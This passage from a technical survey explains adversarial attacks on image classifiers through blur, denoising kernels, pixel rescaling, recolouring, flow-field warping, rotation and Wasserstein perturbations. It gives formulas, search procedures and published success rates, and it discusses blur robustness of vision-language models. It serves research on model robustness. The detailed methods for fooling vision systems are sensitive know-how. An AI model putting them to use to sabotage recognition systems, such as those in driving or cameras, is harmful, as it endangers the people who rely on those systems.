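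The kernel covers N moments during an exposure instead of N neighbouring pixels, and the search starts with no movement and all the weight on the original pixel. In the main experiments, N was at most 15, the attack ran for ten rounds, and each region could move by up to 40% of the image's width and height. This is a loose limit, about 120 pixels in a 299-pixel image. Success was highest for movements at about 45 degrees. Guo and colleagues attribute this to limiting each axis separately, which allows the longest movements along the diagonal.

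Tests of the attack used ImageNet-style photographs from a 2017 competition and four networks of that period. The table gives the percentage of images that fooled each network when the attacker computed them on Inception v3. The last column is for a denoising defence, the highest-ranked entry in the competition. The final two rows are for additive attacks: the repeated gradient-sign method with momentum, and TIDIM, a variant designed to transfer between networks.

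| Attack | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Xception | Denoising defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed Gaussian blur | 34.7 | 22.7 | 18.4 | 26.1 | 16.9 |
| Fixed defocus blur | 30.0 | 16.8 | 11.1 | 18.8 | 12.9 |
| ABBA | 65.6 | 31.2 | 29.7 | 33.5 | 31.0 |
| A kernel for every pixel | 89.2 | 65.5 | 65.8 | 71.2 | 63.1 |
| Additive, with momentum | 97.8 | 47.1 | 46.4 | 47.7 | 6.9 |
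| Additive, TIDIM | 98.5 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 61.3 | 38.3 |

Additive noise is clearly more effective than blur when the attacker has full access to the network. Removing noise does not restore detail lost to blur, and blur attacks lose less of their success than noise attacks when transferred to a network with a defence against noise. ABBA succeeds about as often against the denoising defence as against an undefended Inception v4, whereas the momentum attack's success rate falls from 47.1% to 6.9%.

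Separate movements for the object and the background added little to the attack's success rate. When both shared the same movement and weights, the attack still fooled Inception v3 on 62.4% of images. Blurring only the object fooled it on 21.0%, and blurring only the background on 30.9%.

The weights contributed much more. Guo and colleagues also tested a version in which the attacker could choose the movements but had to give every stage the same weight, as in an exposure during steady motion. It fooled Inception v3 on 36.4% of images, compared with 65.3% for ABBA in the same test. Nearly half of ABBA's success therefore depends on weights that an attacker in front of a camera would find very hard to control.

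The weights also made the blur harder to undo. DeblurGANv2, a network that sharpens blurred photographs, reduced ABBA's success rate on Inception v3 from 65.3% to 31.4%, and the equal-weight version's from 36.4% to 15.2%. After Guo and colleagues retrained DeblurGANv2 on images from their attack, ABBA's success rate fell further, to 22.9%, but the equal-weight version's rose to 26.4%.

To check whether real movement can cause the same errors, the researchers used a simulated neighbourhood with 70 cars. They set the weights equal, made the object and background move together, and computed the most harmful direction and distance. Using the distance to the car, they converted this movement into a path for the simulated camera, then averaged the pictures taken along it. The computed blur fooled Inception v3 on 97.6% of cars, and the blur from the moving camera on 85.3%. On the other three networks,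 the computed blur succeeded on 82.9% to 90.2% of cars, but the camera's blur on only 9.7% to 14.6%. The harmful movement was therefore largely specific to the network for which it was computed.

Guo and colleagues also moved a real phone while photographing a cup with a longer exposure. Inception v3 misclassified both the computed image and the photograph. They adjusted the distance by hand and showed only four more examples, so the test shows that such errors occur but not how often.

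*Natural & Adversarial Bokeh Rendering via Circle-of-Confusion Predictive Network* (2021) applies a similar idea to defocus. Bokeh is the soft background of a photograph taken with a shallow depth of field. The attack changes an estimated depth map, which determines how strongly the renderer blurs each part of the picture. Gradient noise in the depth map appears in the image as uneven blur. The paper also notes that the object in focus must stay sharp for such attacks to look natural.

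### Peak suppression and Gaussian blur

Zhao and Li's first attack, peak suppression, applies the idea of blur to the feature maps that the deep layers of an image classifier produce. These maps are arrays of numbers that are large where the network has detected something characteristic of an object. The attack changes the image so that the largest value in each map moves towards the map's average. It has full access to the network and stops when the classification changes. In one example, a ResNet-18 classified a tractor as a manhole cover after 12 rounds.

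Peak suppression changes pixels freely, so it differs from other additive attacks only in its objective. But the altered images looked less sharp than the originals, which led Zhao and Li to try blurring directly. Suppressing the evidence for one class left little evidence for any other, so in 85.3% of the successful cases of peak suppression, the network's confidence in its wrong answer was below 0.1.

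Their second attack is a Gaussian blur with a separate σ for each colour channel and direction. For a normalised kernel with one σ, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂σ = Σ ∂L/∂k(d) · k(d) · (|d|² − M)/σ³

where M is the weighted average of |d|² over the kernel. Increasing σ moves weight from pixels near the centre to pixels farther out. The attack then follows the gradient as usual.

Zhao and Li tested three networks from the ResNet and DenseNet families on 250 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of five classes. A 9×9 kernel produced error rates of 96.1% on DenseNet-121 and 95.2% on ResNet-50, compared with 44.1% and 47.6% for a 3×3 kernel. The search over σ contributed almost nothing, because it started at σ = 10 and more than 97% of images fooled the networks at the first blur. The attack did much worse with smaller starting values.

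At σ = 10, a corner of a 9×9 window still has 85% of the centre's weight, so the kernel is nearly a plain average. The gradient is also tiny, because it contains the factor 1/σ³, which is 0.001. The experiment therefore shows how these networks respond to a fixed average blur, but provides little evidence about how they respond to an attacker who searches for the worst kernel.

The error rates are also hard to reconcile with those of Guo and colleagues, whose Gaussian blur had a nominal σ of 15 and fooled Inception v3 on only 34.7% of images. The networks and photographs differed, and five classes are a narrow sample of ImageNet's thousand. Zhao and Li assume that a moderate blur leaves the true label unchanged. They warn that software which blurs images to remove noise before classifying them may itself cause errors, even without an attacker.

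### Attacks hidden in denoising

Software in phones and cameras often removes noise by averaging neighbouring pixels, with a different kernel for each pixel. In *Pasadena*, Cheng, Guo and colleagues (2020) asked whether such software could clean a photograph and also make a classifier fail on it. A malicious supplier could use this to sabotage recognition, and a user could use it to prevent others from automatically recognising what a photograph shows.

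The method starts with a noisy image. One network predicts a denoising kernel for every pixel, and another finds edges at several scales. The attacker copies the denoising kernels and modifies the copies to raise the classifier's loss, with a penalty for straying from the originals. The final filter at each pixel is a mixture of the two:

final kernel = M · adversarial kernel + (1 − M) · denoising kernel

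M is close to 1 near important edges and smaller elsewhere, so most of the image receives ordinary denoising. For up to ten rounds, the attacker jointly adjusts the adversarial kernels and how much each edge scale contributes to M.

Cheng and colleagues added noise to competition photographs and attacked Inception v3. Their method fooled it on every image, and the altered images fooled three other networks 72.7% to 78.2% of the time. The best-transferring additive attacks they tested reached 48.3% to 54.6% on the same networks. At weaker settings, the method left the pictures cleaner than the noisy originals by several measures, whereas additive attacks made them noisier. However, image quality fell as success rose. Giving the classifier's loss less weight lowered success from 100% to 99% and raised structural similarity from 0.42 to 0.54.

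The frequency argument doesn't fully apply to this attack. The attack's stated constraint limits the size of the adversarial kernels but doesn't require their weights to be non-negative or to sum to one, so some kernels can sharpen, brighten or darken the image. Because the attacker can also use a separate kernel for every pixel, the attack has much of the freedom of additive noise. Its high success rates are therefore not evidence of what ordinary blur can do.

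### Average blur and worst-case blur

Most research on blur does not involve an attacker who searches for blur that fools the model. The usual test, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including several kinds of blur at fixed strengths, and measures average accuracy. Sayed and Brostow note that its motion blur follows only straight lines.

A model's average error rate across blur kernels can be much lower than its error rate against an attacker who picks the best kernel for each image. Suppose three kernels each cause errors on a different 10% of images. The average error rate is 10%, but the attacker succeeds on 30%. If all three kernels cause errors on the same images, the attacker gains nothing by choosing. A benchmark can distinguish these cases only if it records results for each image.

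Recent papers often call fixed blur "adversarial". *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tunes its models on three preset levels of Gaussian blur and does not search for harmful settings. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests driving systems against Gaussian, median and bilateral blur and four kinds of motion blur, each with settings for its strength. The motion blurs imitate the effect of sound on a camera's stabiliser. Neither paper's result is an upper limit on the damage from blur. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026), by contrast, calls its corruption tests non-adversarial.

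Training on adversarial blur can help against ordinary blur. Guo and colleagues added 200,000 images from their attack to the ImageNet training set and retrained Inception-ResNet v2. Its error on the motion-blur part of ImageNet-C fell from 73.0% to 53.2%. The baseline was trained only on clean images, so adding ordinary motion blur to the training data might have produced much of the same improvement.

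### Current vision-language models

Vision-language models answer questions about images or describe them. Nobody seems to have published an attack that optimises a blur kernel against one, so the evidence on how blur affects these models comes from fixed blur.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open-weight models from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3 families on images altered in 49 ways, most of them at three strengths. The alterations included Gaussian, motion, defocus, glass and zoom blur. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which depends heavily on the picture, and from MMMU-Pro, which requires more reasoning and specialist knowledge.

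On MMBench, the nine models in the main comparison answered between 85% and 91% of questions correctly on clean images. Most mild changes to the images lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, but the mildest glass blur lowered it by 8.1 points on average. A severe reduction in brightness lowered it by only 1.6 points. Removing the image entirely lowered accuracy by about 47 points, so the mildest glass blur removed roughly a sixth of the benefit of seeing the image. Strong zoom blur was among the three most harmful changes tested.

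Neither glass blur nor zoom blur is a convolution with a single kernel. Glass blur imitates a view through frosted glass. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a set of tests for robots, describes it as a Gaussian blur combined with repeated small displacements of pixels. Zoom blur averages copies of the image at different magnifications, so the image smears more near the border than near the centre. Saxena and colleagues conclude that the models are "semantically strong but spatially fragile". The large drop for glass blur could thus be due more to displacing pixels than to averaging them.

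Model size did not determine robustness, and different model families had different weaknesses. This is consistent with earlier work by Tu and colleagues, which, according to *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026), found that encoder architecture strongly affected blur sensitivity among 84 versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The largest model Saxena and colleagues tested has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion at a time, so their figures may not apply to the leading commercial systems.

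*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of how captions change as blur removes evidence from a picture. Under the weakest glass blur, the model LLaVA, with an image encoder called FARE, described a table with a vase of flowers. At the second level the caption still had the table and the vase but no flowers, at the third it described a room with a window, and at the fourth a window with a view of trees. With the paper's own encoder, the vase remained in the caption until the third level. This is only one picture, but the captions drift towards plausible scenes that nobody chose, as one would expect from the frequency argument.

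Training on blurred images seems to be an easy way to reduce some of the weakness. *CAD2DMD-SET* (2025) tested how well the model InternVL2.5-26B read the displays of digital measuring devices. The model scored 32.9 out of 100 before fine-tuning, 88.9 after fine-tuning on images without motion blur, and 95.2 when about a fifth of the training images were blurred. An attacker who searched for the worst blur might still find kernels outside the range used in training.

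## Rescaling, recolouring and moving pixels

Besides blurring an image, an attacker can multiply its pixel values by a factor, recolour the whole image with a single rule, or move its pixels slightly without changing their colours.

### Multiplying pixel values

A multiplicative perturbation gives every value in the image its own factor:

x'ᵢ = rᵢ · xᵢ

The budget is a ratio R, and every factor must lie between 1/R and R. The difference image is (rᵢ − 1) · xᵢ, so the largest change is proportional to the original value. With R = 1.04, a value of 0.9 can rise to 0.936, but a value of 0.1 can rise only to 0.104. Black pixels cannot change, because their values are zero. At this R, rounding in an ordinary image file also removes the change to every value of 12 or less on the 0–255 scale.

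Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, log x'ᵢ = log xᵢ + log rᵢ. The ratio budget is therefore an L∞ budget of log R on the logarithm of the image, and PGD needs little modification. The gradient with respect to log xᵢ is xᵢ times the ordinary gradient, so the two have the same sign. In each round, the attacker multiplies a value by a fixed factor if its gradient is positive and divides by that factor if it is negative.

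For the image (0.8, 0.2, 0.4) and a linear model with gradient (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), an attacker with R = 1.1 can change the image to (0.88, 0.18, 0.44), which raises the loss by 0.053. The largest change to any pixel is 0.08. Additive noise with that same limit would raise the loss by 0.08, because it could also change the two darker pixels by 0.08 each.

*MultAV* (Lo and Patel, 2021) used this update to attack a 3D ResNet-18 that recognises actions in video clips from UCF101, a collection of 13,320 videos in 101 classes. The main attack used R = 1.04 and five rounds with a factor of 1.01. Other versions multiplied only the pixels in a rectangle, in a border around the picture or at 100 scattered positions, and allowed larger factors. For each version, Lo and Patel adversarially trained one network on the multiplicative attack and another on an additive attack of similar strength. The table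 gives the accuracy of each network under the multiplicative attack. Without an attack, the undefended network scored 76.9%.

| Multiplicative attack | Undefended | Trained on additive version | Trained on multiplicative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture, ratio limit | 7.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 |
| Whole picture, L2 version | 2.7 | 9.9 | 16.2 |
| Rectangle | 2.3 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Frame | 0.3 | 51.2 | 66.4 |
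| Scattered pixels | 4.0 | 54.7 | 55.5 |

Training on additive noise thus gave most, but never all, of the protection. Part of the gap in the first row may come from the budgets. The additive training covered changes of up to 4/255, but a ratio of 1.04 lets any value above 100 on the 0–255 scale rise by more than 4. Adding layers that filter noise out of the network's internal features widened this gap from 5 points to more than 11. Lo and Patel tested only video, not still images.

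### Adversarial ink

Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Adversarial Ink*, apply a relative limit to handwriting:

|x'ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε · xᵢ

The background of an MNIST digit is exactly zero, so the attack changes only the strokes. Beerens and Higham display the digits inverted, as dark ink on white paper, and compare the result to a blotchy pen or uneven pressure. On a real scan, paper is close to 1 and ink is close to 0, so the same formula would change the paper and leave the ink almost untouched. An attacker would instead use ε · (1 − xᵢ) as the limit, which Beerens and Higham's method allows because it accepts any list of tolerances.

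The attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong digit:

1. Compute how fast each class score changes with each pixel.
2. Write the change to each pixel as xᵢ · vᵢ. Treating the scores as linear, find the smallest v that gives the target class the highest score and keeps all values between 0 and 1.
3. Take a tenth of this step and recompute the scores and their rates of change.
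4. After about 30 rounds, find the smallest multiple of the total change that still produces the target digit.

The "smallest" change can be defined in two ways. Minimising the largest relative change turned whole areas of ink grey, since changing more pixels by the same percentage doesn't increase that maximum. Minimising the Euclidean length of the change, still leaving the background alone, made the changes less obvious. As expected from the extra constraint, their Euclidean length was greater than in an attack that could also alter the background.

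The constraint also affected which mistakes were easiest to cause. Without it, the smallest change made the network read 42% of nines as sevens and 23% as fours; with it, the figures were 24% and 63%. Beerens and Higham explain that removing the top of a 9's loop leaves a common form of 4, and that a relative limit makes ink much easier to remove than to add.

The main network was small, with one hidden layer of 100 units, and had an accuracy of 97%. A convolutional network with 99% accuracy was harder to fool with unrestricted changes, but most images were just as vulnerable to ink changes as they were with the small network.

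Beerens and Higham found that the attack worked equally well without access to gradients, when they estimated each rate of change by altering one pixel at a time. This takes 785 queries per round, or about 23,500 for 30 rounds, far more than the thousand that NIST gives as typical for recent black-box methods. Each test change was 0.001, about a quarter of the smallest step between pixel values in an ordinary image file, so their estimate also requires a system that accepts unrounded values.

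### One colour rule for all pixels

In a functional perturbation, the attacker chooses one function f and applies it to every pixel:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Recolouring gives all pixels of the same colour the same new colour, so the attacker cannot draw a pattern on a plain wall, and outlines stay where they are. Laidlaw and Feizi argue in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019) that people notice such uniform changes less than separate changes to each pixel, so the changes can be larger. Their attack, ReColorAdv, allows each red, green and blue value to change by up to 0.1, or about 25/255, compared with the usual 8/255 for noise.

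ReColorAdv uses a much more flexible function than the contrast and brightness rule described earlier, which has only two parameters. Its parameters are the new colours assigned to a grid of points in three-dimensional colour space. For a colour between grid points, the attack takes a weighted average of the new colours at the eight corners of the surrounding grid cube, giving nearer corners more weight.

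For a greyscale image, the grid needs only a line of points. Suppose they are at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the attacker moves the middle one to 0.6. A pixel of 0.4 lies four fifths of the way from 0 to 0.5, so it becomes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. In the image (0.8, 0.2, 0.4), the middle grid point has weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 for the three pixels. If the loss gradient with respect to the pixels is (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), the gradient with respect to that point is 0.5×0.4 − 0.3×0.4 + 0.2×0.8 = 0.24, so raising it increases the loss. Raising the second pixel alone would lower the loss, but the attacker cannot treat it separately because the same rule applies to all three pixels.

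Pixels share fewer parameters when the colour grid is finer. In RGB, ReColorAdv uses a grid with 25 points per axis, which gives 15,625 points and 46,875 parameters. A CIFAR-10 image has only 1,024 pixels, and two pixels whose colours are a few grid cells apart have no parameter in common. Without a further limit, the attacker could change many pixels almost independently.

Laidlaw and Feizi therefore require smoothness, meaning that neighbouring grid points must shift by similar amounts in similar directions. If green becomes lighter, so should yellow-green. They define this as a strict limit, but found it hard to enforce and replaced it with a penalty:

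minimise adversarial loss + 0.05 × (sum of differences between the shifts of neighbouring grid points)

The adversarial loss here falls as the classifier becomes more wrong. The attacker clips every parameter after each step, so no colour can change by more than the limit. But smoothness has no fixed limit, so the attack can give up some of it to make the classifier wrong.

The attack's results also depend on how it represents colour. Equal distances in RGB can look very different to people. CIELUV, an alternative with one number for brightness and two for colour, makes distances roughly match perceived differences. In one example from Laidlaw and Feizi, the RGB attack left bright green blotches and the CIELUV attack did not. The CIELUV attack was also stronger, reducing an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.0%, compared with 5.9% for RGB. Converting images to greyscale before classification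 did not help. A network trained on greyscale images scored 4.1% under the attack, which could still change their brightness.

### Why recolouring and noise reach more together

Laidlaw and Feizi prove that an attacker who combines a colour rule with additive noise can produce images that neither could produce alone. In their proof, the colour rule multiplies a whole greyscale image by one factor c between 1 − ε₂ and 1 + ε₂, and the noise then changes each pixel by at most ε₁, where ε₁ is smaller than ε₂. The proof assumes that at least one pixel in the original image is brighter than ε₁/ε₂.

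Let ε₁ = 0.03 and ε₂ = 0.1, and take the two-pixel image (0.5, 0.8). The attacker multiplies it by 0.9, which gives (0.45, 0.72), and then adds 0.03 to the first pixel, which gives (0.48, 0.72). Noise alone cannot produce this image because the second pixel has fallen by 0.08, which is more than ε₁. Multiplication alone cannot either, because the first pixel requires c = 0.96 and the second requires c = 0.9.

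The same steps work for any image that meets the condition. The bright pixel falls by ε₂ times its value, which is more than ε₁, and this determines the factor, 1 − ε₂. The first pixel is then ε₁ too bright for that factor. Laidlaw and Feizi state the theorem for a set of original images, but the argument holds only for one original at a time, because the altered image could be within ε₁ of another image in the set. The theorem also doesn't show how much more harmful the additional images are, and noise with a budget of ε₁ + ε₂ could produce all of them.

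### ReColorAdv against trained defences

To measure the harm, Laidlaw and Feizi trained CIFAR-10 networks against different attacks and tested them. The noise budget was 8/255. The flow attack, described below, moves pixels. The table gives percentage accuracy for ReColorAdv in CIELUV.

| Model trained against | No attack | Recolouring | Noise | Flow | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
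| Recolouring | 88.7 | 45.8 | 5.7 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Noise | 84.8 | 50.6 | 30.6 | 16.0 | 2.2 |
| Flow | 82.7 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 26.2 | 0.0 |
| All three | 88.9 | 17.2 | 7.3 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| Noise, with TRADES | 84.4 | 59.2 | 53.6 | 26.6 | 5.7 |

Training against noise protected the network from recolouring better than training against recolouring did. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that robustness carries over between these two attacks because both change each pixel without moving it. Training against the flow attack barely helped with the other two.

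The very low scores in the last column are partly due to weak training. The best model used TRADES, a training method designed for additive noise, and kept 53.6% accuracy under noise, compared with 30.6% for the network that Laidlaw and Feizi trained against noise. Their network trained against all three attacks was also less accurate under each single attack than their noise-trained network. The models date from 2019, so the results show that the defences of that time failed against the combination, but they don't rule out a defence that would succeed.

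### Hue, lightness and vignetting

Simpler colour attacks need much smaller searches. A hue shift turns every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel, so it has one parameter and leaves greys unchanged. An attacker can try all 360 whole-degree shifts, which also avoids the need for gradients. Laidlaw and Feizi report that the usual conversion from RGB to hue has abrupt jumps in its derivative, so they had to replace it with an approximation.

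A lightness attack can raise every pixel value to a power, x' = x^γ. Black and white stay fixed, and the greys between them become lighter or darker. The pixels keep their order from dark to bright, so the attacker cannot make a grey road brighter than a white line.

Vignetting darkens a photograph towards its corners. It multiplies each pixel by a factor that falls with distance from the centre, so it is a multiplicative perturbation with only a few parameters. A shadow multiplies the pixels in one region by a factor below one. Neither is a functional perturbation, because two pixels of the same colour in different places can receive different factors.

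Uniform changes in lighting seem fairly harmless to current vision-language models, because severe darkening had little effect in tests by Saxena and colleagues. But they applied the same darkening to every image, and an attacker who chose the position, shape and colour of the light could do more damage.

### Moving pixels with a flow field

A flow field gives every pixel of the new image a horizontal displacement Δu and a vertical displacement Δv. These point to the place in the original from which the new pixel takes its colour:

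x'(u, v) = x(u + Δu, v + Δv)

The attacker looks up the colour of each new pixel in the old image, so every new pixel gets exactly one colour. If the attacker instead moved old pixels to new positions, some positions would get two colours and others none.

The displacements are usually fractions of a pixel, so each one points to a location between four original pixels. Bilinear interpolation takes a weighted average of these four. A pixel at horizontal distance a and vertical distance b from the location has weight (1 − a)(1 − b). If the location is a quarter of a pixel to the right of the top-left pixel and half a pixel below it, the two left-hand pixels have weights of 0.375 each and the two right-hand pixels 0.125 each.

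These weights are never negative and sum to one, so a displacement of less than one pixel applies a small blur kernel chosen separately for each pixel. The result lies between the erosion and the dilation of the image over a 3×3 window, so it never needs clipping. The blur can be noticeable, since a sideways shift of half a pixel averages pairs of neighbours. An attack that seems only to move pixels may therefore succeed partly because it blurs them.

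Shifting an image slightly can change its pixel values a lot. Suppose a CIFAR-10-sized picture, black on the left half and white on the right, is shifted sideways by one pixel. One column of 32 pixels changes from one extreme to the other in all three colours, so 96 values change. The L2 length of the change is √96, or about 9.8, nearly twenty times the usual budget of 0.5. A viewer still sees two halves with an equally sharp edge between them, and would have to know exactly where the edge was before to notice the shift.

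### Searching for a flow field

Moving the point from which a pixel takes its value has an effect only where the image varies. The loss gradient with respect to the displacement is therefore the loss gradient at that pixel multiplied by the local slope of the image. It is zero in uniform areas and largest at edges.

In the four-pixel row (0.2, 0.2, 0.8, 0.8) with loss gradient (0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1), small displacements change only the two middle pixels. Taking the second pixel's colour from further right raises the loss by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 per pixel of displacement. Taking the third pixel's colour from further left raises it by 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. To achieve a given increase with the smallest Euclidean displacement, the attacker moves each source in proportion to its effect on the loss. For an increase of 0.117, the sources move 0.45 to the right and 0.30 to the left, and the row becomes (0.2,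 0.47, 0.62, 0.8).

In *ADef*, Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson (2018) built an attack from this calculation. In each round, the attack computes how far the true class's score exceeds that of each candidate wrong class, and finds the smallest flow field that would close each gap if the model were linear. It smooths the field with a Gaussian filter so that neighbouring pixels move together, chooses the wrong class that needs the smallest movement, deforms the image and repeats until the label changes. An attack counted as a success if no pixel moved more than three pixels in total.

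| Model | Success rate | Average of largest displacement | Average L∞ size of difference image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | 99.9% | 1.09 pixels | 0.69 |
| Inception v3 on ImageNet | 98.9% | 0.60 pixels | 0.20 |
| ResNet-101 on ImageNet | 99.8% | 0.56 pixels | 0.19 |

The most altered value in the ImageNet photographs changed by about 50/255, about twelve times the standard ImageNet budget, although typically no pixel moved by more than about 0.6 of a pixel's width. A movement of more than a pixel is easier to see on a digit only 28 pixels wide.

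The stAdv attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) optimises the entire flow field together. It minimises the adversarial loss for a chosen wrong class plus 0.05 times a flow loss. The flow loss is a form of the total variation described earlier, so it doesn't penalise a shift of the whole picture, and it sets no maximum displacement. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the attack produced the chosen class at least 98.8% of the time. The displacements clustered at the edges of objects, as the gradient suggests they should.

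Xiao and colleagues also showed 93 online workers pairs of ImageNet-style photographs, each an original and its altered version, for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The workers chose the altered one in 47% of 2,740 comparisons, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart. The photographs were 299 pixels wide, so the result does not cover the smaller MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, where the same movement is larger relative to the object.

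Training networks against noise protected them much less from stAdv than from additive attacks. On CIFAR-10, two additive attacks fooled the trained networks on 5% to 23% of images, while stAdv fooled them on 30% to 49%. Xiao and colleagues seem to have computed the altered images on undefended networks, so an attacker with access to the defended ones could fool them more often. In Laidlaw and Feizi's test, stAdv reduced a noise-trained network's accuracy to 16%.

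Averaging each pixel with its eight neighbours before classification restored the right answer for 45% to 80% of the stAdv images. When Xiao and colleagues included this averaging in the network they attacked, the attack's success rate returned to nearly 100%.

Later attacks moved different parts of the image or searched for the flow field differently. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) displaces colour information, and *STBA* (2024) displaces fine detail, estimating gradients from the model's outputs. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) uses one flow field for all images. Face morphing warps two portraits until their features line up and then averages them, so it brings in colours from a second photograph, which a flow field cannot do.

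### Rotation and translation

A rotation with a shift is a flow field with only three parameters, an angle and two distances. Straight lines stay straight and distances within the picture stay the same. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width and height. They compared three ways of finding the worst combination:

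- Gradient search took 200 PGD steps from a random starting point.
- Random search tried ten combinations and kept the worst.
- Grid search tried 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, or 775 combinations.

The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks in percent.

| Data | Unchanged images | One random change | Gradient search | Worst of ten random | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
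| MNIST | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| ImageNet | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as much damage as a single random change. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms in separate experiments that grid search finds the most harmful rotations and shifts.

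Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss for individual images and found many low peaks, so a search that only climbs usually stops at one of them. On MNIST there were fewer peaks, but also large flat regions where the gradient gives no direction. Mądry and colleagues, by contrast, found that different random starts reached similar losses with additive noise. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that the peaks are a greater obstacle when there are few parameters. An attacker who can adjust only an angle and two distances has fewer ways to continue from a peak than one who can adjust thousands of pixel values.

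Rotation reduced accuracy more than shifting did. On CIFAR-10, the worst shift alone left 66.2% accuracy and the worst rotation alone 24.7%. Both operations push parts of the picture out of view and fill the gaps with black, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture visible. Grid search still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so lost content does not explain the errors.

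Adversarial training against L∞ noise gave almost no protection. It raised accuracy under grid search from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST.

### Moving brightness: the Wasserstein distance

A flow field can change the total brightness of a picture. If the second pixel of the four-pixel row copies its right-hand neighbour, the row becomes (0.2, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8) and its sum rises from 2.0 to 2.6. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, instead treat brightness as a material that the attacker can move but not create or destroy. They first divide the image by its sum, so that the total is one. The Wasserstein distance between two images is the cost of the cheapest way to rearrange one into the other:

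W(x, z) = minimum of Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ

Here Πᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j, and Cᵢⱼ is the cost per unit moved, such as the distance in pixels. The amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its value in x, and the amounts arriving must add up to its value in z. If the cost is the distance in pixels, moving a tenth of the total brightness by one pixel adds 0.1 to the sum.

Blur is a fairly small change under this distance. The kernel (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) moves half of the brightness by one pixel, so away from the borders it adds at most 0.5 to the distance, however sharp the edges are. Shifting a bright shape on a black background by one pixel gives a distance of exactly 1. Faint noise across a large black background can give a large distance, because the brightness for it has to come from far away. In Wong and colleagues' MNIST example, the changes accordingly follow the digit's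 strokes, whereas L∞ noise also alters the background.

With a budget of 0.1, their attack reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%. Shifting a bright shape by one pixel takes ten times this budget, so small local movements were enough. The same attack only reduced accuracy from 66% to 61% on a network with certified training against L∞ noise. Adversarial training on the attack gave 76% accuracy under attack and 80.7% on unaltered images.

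The difficult part of the search is projection, which means finding the nearest image within the budget. This requires choosing how much brightness to move between every pair of pixels, which is more than 600,000 amounts for a 28×28 digit. Wong and colleagues allow movement only between nearby pixels and add a term that favours spreading the brightness over many routes. With this term, the problem can be solved approximately by the Sinkhorn iteration, a fast procedure that repeatedly rescales the amounts until the totals leaving and reaching each pixel are correct.

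*Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (Hu, Salman and colleagues, 2020) identifies two faults in this threat model. First, dividing an image by the sum of its pixel values discards overall brightness, so a dimmed image has a distance of zero from the original. Dividing every pixel by 30 made Wong and colleagues' defended MNIST network misclassify 86% of digits. Second, clipping pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 after projection can push an image back outside the budget. With stronger attacks, clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average. The paper corrects these faults by requiring total brightness to stay the same and building the pixel range into the projection.

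They also strengthened the search by taking larger steps along the gradient rather than its signs. At one intermediate budget, the defended CIFAR-10 network had 82% accuracy under the original attack and 20% under the new one. On MNIST, the figures were 94% and 39%. Most of the robustness Wong and colleagues had measured was therefore due to the weakness of their attack. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) traces part of this weakness to the approximate projection, which returned images much closer to the original than the budget required.

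An attacker can avoid this projection by choosing different parameters. *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (2021) runs PGD on the amounts of brightness moved instead of on the pixel values, which makes the projection much faster. In initial experiments with at most 30 rounds, this attack was about 160 times faster per image than Wong and colleagues' attack, but the perturbations it found were about 1.2 times larger.

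## Comparing and combining operations

ADef's flow fields fooled Inception v3 more often than the motion-blur attack ABBA did. This doesn't show that displacement is more dangerous than blur, because ADef limits how far each pixel moves while ABBA limits how far an object smears, and neither limit converts into a noise budget such as 4/255. Even limits in the same unit may not be equivalent, since displacing an image by one pixel leaves its edges sharp, while blurring it over one pixel softens them.

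Success rates are hard to compare across operations without a common measure of size, because almost any operation can reach 100% if it is allowed to change the image enough. A wide enough blur, for example, turns a photograph into nearly one colour. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks against eight attacks, each with its own size scale, at settings that ranged from 2 to 612,000.

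### Pixel norms and structural similarity

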